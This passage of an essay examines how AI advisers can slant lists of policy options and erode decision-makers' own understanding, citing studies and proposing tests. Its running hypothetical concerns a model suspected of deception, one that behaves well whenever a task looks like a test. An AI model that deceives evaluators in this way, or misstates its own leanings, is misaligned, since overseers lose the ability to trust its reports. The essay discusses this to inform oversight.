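| Best argument against it | A company has no federal standard to fail | Approval may come after risky internal use | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

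> You could also support none of them. The administration's current approach would then continue, including its 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside safety auditors. Or you could ask for changes, such as an earlier start for SAFE. Before you decide, it would help to find out when the other two would take effect.

The stacked list presents two features that all the bills share as if only MONITOR had them. It also gives MONITOR the most detail and the only flattering label, and puts it between a "weak" bill and an alarming one. The criteria the list uses for SAFE cover only burdens. The list leaves out SAFE's Republican backer, which might have mattered to the senator, and doesn't mention what happens if Congress passes nothing.

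The second list is still slightly biased. Its alphabetical order seems impartial, but it also runs from the least prescriptive bill to the strongest, which puts MONITOR in the middle, where it can look like a comfortable compromise. "SAFE" is a loaded name chosen by people who want the bill to pass. Choosing the "best arguments" also takes judgment, and each bill's supporters should have a chance to correct the arguments given for it.

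An options paper must also choose which proposals to leave out. The first version of FRONTIER, from July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A senator who wants one rule for the whole country would miss that option if the paper left it out. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If the senator's AI is Anthropic's Claude, it could appear to be lobbying if it includes the draft, or concealing it if it doesn't. Claude would do best to list Anthropic's draft with the criticism and disclose that Anthropic also made Claude.

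### AlgorithmWatch's checks

In June 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies how automated systems affect society, published guidelines for politicians and officials who use chatbots. Helming and Marsh's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* starts with the question of how best to reduce urban traffic. One answer recommends charging drivers at busy times as the most efficient solution. Another recommends expanding public transport, on the grounds that it serves all income levels equally. Both answers are factually defensible but use different criteria for "best", so an official who only checks the facts will approve whichever one the chatbot gives.

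Helming and Marsh therefore want officials to treat each answer as a first draft full of choices that somebody else made. They suggest two swap tests. In the first, the official changes the stated audience or concern and checks whether the recommendation changes. In the second, the official gives the chatbot the same argument but attributes it to a different source, such as a think tank instead of a charity, and then to no source. If the chatbot's assessment of the argument changes, the source's name may be affecting it.

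If a company ran the first test on the pause question, with the head of safety and the head of product each submitting the same files, one run of each wouldn't be enough. If half of all answers include the joint pause whoever asks, two answers will differ on whether they include it half the time. Ten runs of each would be more informative. If the joint pause appeared in nine of the answers to the head of safety and two of the answers to the head of product, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

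A chatbot can be right to give different people different answers. Somebody who asks how to reduce traffic without hurting low-income commuters should get a different answer from somebody who asks for the cheapest method. It is a problem when the chatbot adapts its answer to the reader and presents the result as neutral analysis.

The guidelines also warn that if several officials get similar options from chatbots, they should treat the similarity as "shared influence, not consensus". This matters more for a legislature than for a company. One biased list misleads one senator, but if dozens of offices ask the same model about AI regulation, an option it tends to omit could disappear from the whole debate, and the offices' matching lists would seem to confirm each other.

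Finally, one named person should keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the official accepted or doubted, and which other framings the official considered. A second person should check it. In an invented scene at the end of the guidelines, an official lists the people affected and the main trade-offs before opening the chatbot, so that a manager can later see what changed. Helming and Marsh also tell managers to send work back if the record is missing.

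These checks suit some kinds of stacking better than others.

| Kind of stacking | Most relevant check in the guidelines | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing options | A list made before using the chatbot; an open question to experts | Asking people who would lose from every option listed |
| Extremes around a favoured middle | Criticism of the shortlist from several viewpoints | Removing the extremes and choosing again |
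| Order | None | Shuffling the list for each reader |
| Loaded labels | Removing the source's name, which leaves the wording | Having each option's supporters describe it |
| Unequal detail | A second reader | The same questions and length for each option |
| Choice of criteria | Swapping the concern or audience | Asking what would make each option the best |
| Default | None | Asking what happens if nobody decides |

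The swap test for concerns is the most useful of these, because it exposes a choice of criteria that a fact-checker would never notice. Missing options are harder to catch, because an option that the model never proposes to anyone will be absent from both sides of a swap. The list made beforehand and the open question to experts are better protection, provided the official and the experts don't overlook the same options as the model. In November 1964, a swap test on the working group would have found little, because nearly everyone in it accepted that the United States had to increase the pressure.

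The guidelines rest on research about how chatbots vary and how people use them, but their example scenes are fictional, and they include no trial showing that officials who follow them make fairer lists. The record also covers only the chatbot's influence on the official. An official who wants the minister to choose MONITOR can document every prompt honestly and still slant the final page toward that option, so a custodian should see the paper before the minister does.

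### Stating the preference openly

If every list of options is slanted, advisers have more reason to state a verdict openly, where readers can contest it. A senator can ask why her adviser would support MONITOR, but she is unlikely to ask why the adviser gave it four lines and FRONTIER one. Hashim and colleagues openly call SAFE the strongest of the three bills and welcome all of them as "an immensely positive sign", so a reader who worries about excessive regulation knows to look elsewhere for the drawbacks. A reader of an unsigned briefing with the same selection of facts would get no such warning.

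This is a good argument about order, labels and emphasis, because readers who know the direction of the slant can correct for it. It is much weaker for omissions. McNamara stated his recommendation openly, but his memorandum still gave Johnson no worked-out plan for withdrawal to compare with expanding the war. Stating a verdict openly also has a drawback, since readers who see it first may judge the whole list in light of it, as shoppers did with AI summaries of product reviews.

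An AI can get most of the benefit by showing the list first, asking the senator what is missing and which option she favours so far, and only then disclosing its own view. It could also say where the list is most open to challenge:

> I lean towards MONITOR. A supporter of SAFE would object that I made too much of the 18-month delay, which Congress could shorten. A supporter of FRONTIER would object that I treated binding standards as an advantage without asking what they would cost. Those two points are worth checking before you rely on my table.

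The senator's staff would still need the swap tests, because a model may describe its own leanings inaccurately. But they would know where to start, and could take both objections to the people most likely to make them.

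## Do decision-makers keep their own understanding?

Even after a senator has checked her list of options for missing bills and loaded labels, she has to defend her vote in committee, where she can't consult the chatbot while a colleague questions her. She needs strategic understanding, which is the ability to explain her decision, say what would change it, and adapt it on the spot. Advocates of decision maps and of questions expect those formats to protect this ability better than verdicts do. Few researchers have tested this, partly because understanding is harder to measure than what people usually report after using an AI.

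### What satisfaction, confidence and accuracy leave out

A person can be satisfied with an AI's advice, feel confident and get the right answer without understanding why it is right. In the trivia experiment, participants liked Socratic questions about as much as direct answers, although the questions did not significantly improve accuracy. On the visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their scores.

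Decision-makers' accuracy with the AI's help does not show whether they understand the questions themselves. A minister who works through every question and gets 90% right scores the same as one who copies the answers of an AI that is right 90% of the time. The difference appears only when the AI is unavailable or somebody asks the second minister to explain an answer.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how misleading such scores can be. They had 124 people arrange six objects in order using five logical clues. Participants first worked alone, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an AI to reveal an object's position, then alone again. The researchers' predictions of final speed, based on speed in the middle phase, were about 6% too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who had not.

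Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which is what people can do during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) applies this distinction to the records that AI companies keep. Anthropic's Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations, classifies about 57% of AI use as augmentation, where people work with the AI, and 43% as automation. These figures can't show whether a junior official who drafts every options paper with Claude is learning to write one alone, because they measure how people use the skills they already have.

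### Four tests without the AI

In an *explanation test*, the decision-maker explains her decision and the options she rejected. The test includes the rejected options because anybody can memorise the case for a choice already made. For example, a chief executive who has paused training should be able to argue for continuing it well enough that the head of product would call her argument fair. Fluent speakers can bluff, so two raters who don't know what kind of AI advice she received should score her explanation against a list of points written beforehand.

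A *changed-premise test* alters one fact and asks for a new decision. Suppose half the interpretability team resigns on the first day of a pause that was justified mainly by the work that team would do. A chief executive who understood the decision will reconsider it, but one who remembers only that the model may be deceptive won't see why the resignations matter. Researchers can check whether the new decision fits the reasons she gave for the old one, even though they cannot say which new decision is correct. They should also include changes that ought to make no difference, to identify people who change their decision whenever they are asked again.

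In a *planted-error test*, researchers put a mistake in the case file or in the AI's advice to see whether people notice it. A mistake in the reasoning, such as treating two findings as independent when the same faulty software produced both, is better than a wrong percentage, which would mostly test attention. People who flag everything will catch every error, so researchers also have to count false alarms.

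Finally, in a *delayed test*, people who used the AI tool decide a new case without it some weeks later, and researchers compare them with a group that never had the tool. The scores in the following example are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| | Had AI | Never had AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score while the first group has the AI | 80 | 65 | +15 |
| Score weeks later, with nobody using AI | 55 | 62 | −7 |

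The AI produced an assisted gain of 15 points and a retained loss of 7. A researcher who knew that everyone had started at 65, but had no group without AI for comparison, would report a loss of 10. The group without AI also lost 3 points, perhaps because the later case was harder.

If every decision counts equally, the AI is still worth having unless people work without it more than about two thirds of the time. Let u be the share of decisions they make unaided. The gain outweighs the loss when:

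15(1 − u) > 7u

which simplifies to u < 15/22, or about 68%. But decisions rarely count equally, and a chief executive may lack the AI for the one that matters most.

### Four effects of using an AI repeatedly

People also change while they have the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a study should estimate. To illustrate them, suppose the 55 in the example is the score of people who have just lost the AI. Suppose also that, on the same day, people who have used it throughout and still have it score 76, and first-time users score 79.

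| Effect | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time users with people who never had AI | 79 − 62 = 17 |
| Habituation | Long-term users with first-time users | 76 − 79 = −3 |
| Global | Long-term users with people who never had AI | 76 − 62 = 14 |
| Skilling | People who have just lost the AI with people who never had it | 55 − 62 = −7 |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. A company that measured only the global effect would see a 14-point gain and keep the tool, without learning that its managers were getting less out of it and had become worse at working alone. Measuring the habituation effect doesn't show why it happened. Managers may have started to accept everything the AI tells them, or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which.

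A review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance found that only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use. The review's framework covers tools that recommend a single action (the verdict format), although the researchers think the same ideas apply more widely. Anyone comparing formats would have to estimate the effects separately for each one. Repeating the unaided test after a few weeks would also be worthwhile, because people who have just lost a tool may do badly for a day and then recover.

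### Experiments that compared formats

The best-known evidence that a format can affect learning predates today's chatbots. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions: one before any AI help, one with help and one afterwards. The table shows people's average improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so someone who goes from 60% right to 70% has gained 25%. The last column shows how much the same people improved on other facts, for which they had no AI help and were told only whether each answer was right.

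| Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, when told only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 42% | 34% | 14% |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than simply finding out whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result.

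The middle row weakens the case for having leaders decide first and hear the AI's verdict afterwards. That order can reduce over-reliance, but here people learned nothing extra from it. They may have kept their answer or swapped it for the AI's without connecting the explanation to what they already knew.

The explanation that did teach people left the last step to them. It stated that avocados are high in fat, and the reader had to notice which meal contained avocado. For the pause question, the AI could point out that a deceptive model would behave well whenever a task looked like a test. The chief executive would then have to work out what that means for the false reports, which stopped when testers reworded the task. This works only if she can take that last step. When Le and colleagues removed the answer from their house-price evidence, many people couldn't tell which price the evidence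 supported.

There are several reasons to treat these results with caution. Each row comes from a separate experiment with different participants, so people were not randomly assigned to the three formats. The AI was always right, and a session typically took about six minutes. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment but to the recommended answer in the others. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the bare explanation (39%) than people who don't (26%). Buçinca and colleagues found that an AI can give its answer and still teach if its explanation addresses the choice a person would probably have made.

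In a much longer experiment, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave more than 200 chess students a 12-week training programme, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Every student received automatic tips at key moments, and some, chosen at random, could also request help at any time. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's page, explains that the requested help revealed solutions. Students who could request help improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who had only the tips, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

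This counts against the compromise of giving leaders a verdict whenever they ask for one. The chess students had joined a training programme and presumably wanted to learn, yet being able to ask for the solution seems to have made them learn less. A chief executive about to go into a board meeting has less reason to resist asking. Unlike in governance, though, a chess player soon finds out whether a move was bad.

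Wu and colleagues varied the penalty for requesting AI help instead of the format of the help. One group lost a tenth of a point for each request, another lost almost twice as much, and a third had no AI. Between the first and last phases, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, the group with the larger penalty by 1.66, and the group with the smaller penalty by 1.32. These differences are only weak evidence, since chance could easily have produced them.

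People who worked on a puzzle for longer before asking for help improved more, and once the researchers had allowed for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. That could explain why answering first didn't help in the nutrition experiment, where a first answer took seconds. To learn anything, a chief executive may need to work on the pause question for 20 minutes, not just make a quick provisional choice. But people who work longer by themselves may be people who would improve anyway.

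### Experiments that compared AI with no AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) compared programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with and without AI. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers had to build two features, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. On a later quiz, taken without AI, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished the features about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance.

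The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. This is worrying if people are to supervise AI, because supervisors will need that skill more than the ability to write code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to do it.

The engineers could, in effect, choose the format of the AI's help, and their quiz scores varied widely with that choice. Four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the better engineers may have asked better questions to begin with. A fair test would randomly assign people to an AI that only explains or an AI that also writes the code.

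Conversation with an AI doesn't necessarily teach people to judge for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first.

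The second figure may not reflect a serious loss of skill. People judged the new items after up to nine rounds of conversation about each of four others, so tiredness could have lowered their accuracy. Their accuracy at the start of each session, when they were fresh, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. The study had no group that never used the chatbot, so Rani and colleagues can't separate the effect of the AI from that of boredom or harder items. It is safer to conclude that a month of conversations with a persuasive and usually correct chatbot taught people no lasting skill.

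However, 18 participants who began as sceptics came to believe that they were learning from the AI. Another participant reported being "fairly passive in this process" while the chatbot checked the facts. If a company asked its managers whether the AI had improved their judgment, they could say yes even if they had learned nothing.

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversational habits associated with better judgment. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation but better afterwards. When it played devil's advocate, they tended to do worse both times. The team examined 21 such habits, so some of these patterns are probably due to chance. Still, the result for guiding questions fits the argument for that format and is worth testing in a proper experiment.

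Professionals with decades of practice may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues studied 19 Polish doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. Their four clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% on days without it (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

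Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, mentions another study that suggests a mechanism. It found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when such an AI was running. The doctors may get used to waiting for the machine to mark something. A chief executive whose AI always lists the cruxes could likewise stop looking for others.

But the clinics saw somewhat different patients in the two periods, and Zhou doubts that the researchers could adjust for every difference. They also didn't report how long the doctors spent on each search, and hurried doctors find less. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, adds that the season or a general trend could explain the drop. It found no other study with direct evidence of clinical deskilling.

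Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

The designs differ so much that the results are hard to combine.

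| | Compared formats? | Group without AI? | When people worked unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | Yes, in separate experiments | No, but everyone faced some facts without AI help | Minutes later |
| Wu and colleagues | No, the price of help | Yes | Minutes later |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Minutes later |
| Rani and colleagues | No | No | Minutes later, and again after two weeks |
| Budzyń's colonoscopy study | No | No, only a period before AI | On days without AI, over three months |

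No study in the table included the full delayed test, with a comparison group and a gap of weeks. The programmers' quiz measured understanding of what they had just done, while the other tests mostly measured performance on new items. None required people to revise a decision after a premise had changed, which is the part of strategic understanding a chief executive would need on day 40 of a pause.

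### A conference that makes authors explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has started testing authors' understanding without waiting for better experiments. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. The organisers feared that such authors would attend the conference and be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

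For the 2027 conference, authors therefore have to submit a 20 to 30 minute video with each paper. At least one author must appear in it and explain the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

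This is a fairly weak explanation test, though it carries a real penalty. An author can read out an AI-written script, and nobody can interrupt a recording to change a premise. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years, so reviewers probably won't watch many of the videos. The organisers call all their new policies experiments.

A company's board could easily run a stricter version, because the chief executive is in the room and directors can ask questions. The board also has a greater need for one. Other people or a computer can check a proof, which stays correct even if its author understands none of it. Nobody can check a decision to pause in that way, so the board has to rely more on whether the person who made the decision can defend it.

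### A trial with officials and executives

To test whether a format protects strategic understanding, researchers could write a series of cases in which a company or government must decide what to do about a risky AI model. They would randomly assign officials and laboratory executives to work without AI, with a verdict and its reasons, or with a decision map. The verdict and map for each case should come from the same analysis, so that only the format differs between those two groups.

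| Week | Task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone decides a case without AI, which gives a starting score |
| 1 to 7 | Each person decides one case a week with the assigned help |
| 8 | Each person decides the pause question with the assigned help, then explains it and responds to changed premises without AI |
| 16 | Everyone decides a new case and looks for planted errors, without AI |

In week 8, the researchers might tell participants that an outside team has found the false reports in a model with no motive to deceive, or that a pause would cost slightly more than expected. The outside team's finding should matter to almost anyone who paused for fear of deception, while the extra cost should matter only to people who were close to their threshold for pausing. The explanation participants have just given should show whether they were close to it.

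To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would have participants start and stop using the AI at different times. With eight weekly cases, their full design needs 16 timetables: participants use the AI throughout, never use it, start in any week from the second to the eighth, or stop in any of those weeks. They accept that a simpler design may be better when participants are scarce, as executives will be. A compromise would be to take the AI away from a few people in week 5 and give it to a few members of the unaided group for the first time in week 8.

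The smaller the difference the trial must detect, the more people it needs. If final scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a retained loss of 7 points by the usual statistical standards takes about 72 people in each group, or about 37 if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7. Even with that correlation, detecting a difference of 3.5 points between the verdict and the map would take about 150 people in each group. A single laboratory doesn't have that many senior managers, but several governments could run the trial in the courses they already hold for officials.

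Keeping the groups intact would be harder than recruiting them. Of the 105 people who began the month-long study of fake news, 28 dropped out, even though they were paid for each session. Officials in the unaided group could also use a chatbot at home, so they would need to decide the cases under supervision. Even then, they would be without AI only for these cases, and could have used it before.

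The results could help a company choose a format. Suppose people with the verdict score 80 while they have the AI, and people with the map score 78. In week 16, the verdict group scores 55, the map group scores 61, and the group that worked without AI scores 62. The map would then have given two points less immediate help than the verdict, but prevented six of the seven points by which the verdict group later trailed the group without AI. If both AI groups scored 55 in week 16, a company would have no reason to choose the map to protect its managers' understanding.

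### What leaders never understood

Leaders have always depended on people who know more than they do. A health minister can't reproduce the statistics behind a vaccine's approval, and few voters would want her to spend time learning how. If she can trust her officials' analysis, a critic may fairly ask why she should understand more when the adviser is an AI.

When a minister relies on an expert, someone in her department still understands the decision and can warn her when circumstances change. If the expert copied the analysis from a chatbot, there may be no such person. An organisation can accept that its leaders don't understand everything as long as it knows who understands each part. Similarly, STOC requires only one of a paper's authors to explain it.

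In AI governance, unlike with vaccines, the AI giving advice may be the subject of the decision. The chief executive in the pause question suspects that her company's latest model is deceptive, so she can't safely ask it for advice, and the company's other models may be deceptive too, because they were trained similarly. Using a rival's model would mean sending the rival the safety team's findings. She might therefore have to make this decision with less help from AI than any other that year. Any lasting loss of her own understanding would do the most harm then.

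A chief executive who can explain every option may become overconfident and overrule an AI that has read more of the evidence. If she stops listening to it, she loses the 15-point gain from AI assistance in the example. She needs to understand enough to know when to rely on advice, which is much less than the safety team knows.

The chief executive needs to know which facts her decision depends on and who disputes them, but she doesn't have to know how interpretability tools work or calculate a likelihood ratio. In 2003, President Bush could have judged the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes better without learning any metallurgy, if he had known that the Energy Department's experts disputed it and had asked why. The chief executive must also know how much delay she would accept to avoid a disaster, because nobody else can settle that for her. And she needs to know what would make her reverse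 the decision, and whom she would call to do it. Ideally, she and her managers will have argued through such a reversal in an exercise.

A board can largely check in 20 minutes whether a decision-maker understands her own decision. Before the company acts, she explains the decision without notes or a chatbot and makes the best case for the option she rejected. A director then asks what she would do if one fact were different, for example if the outside team had found a fault in the monitoring or a rival had agreed to pause. If she can't answer, the board can stop the training run for a day while she works it out with the people who ran the tests.
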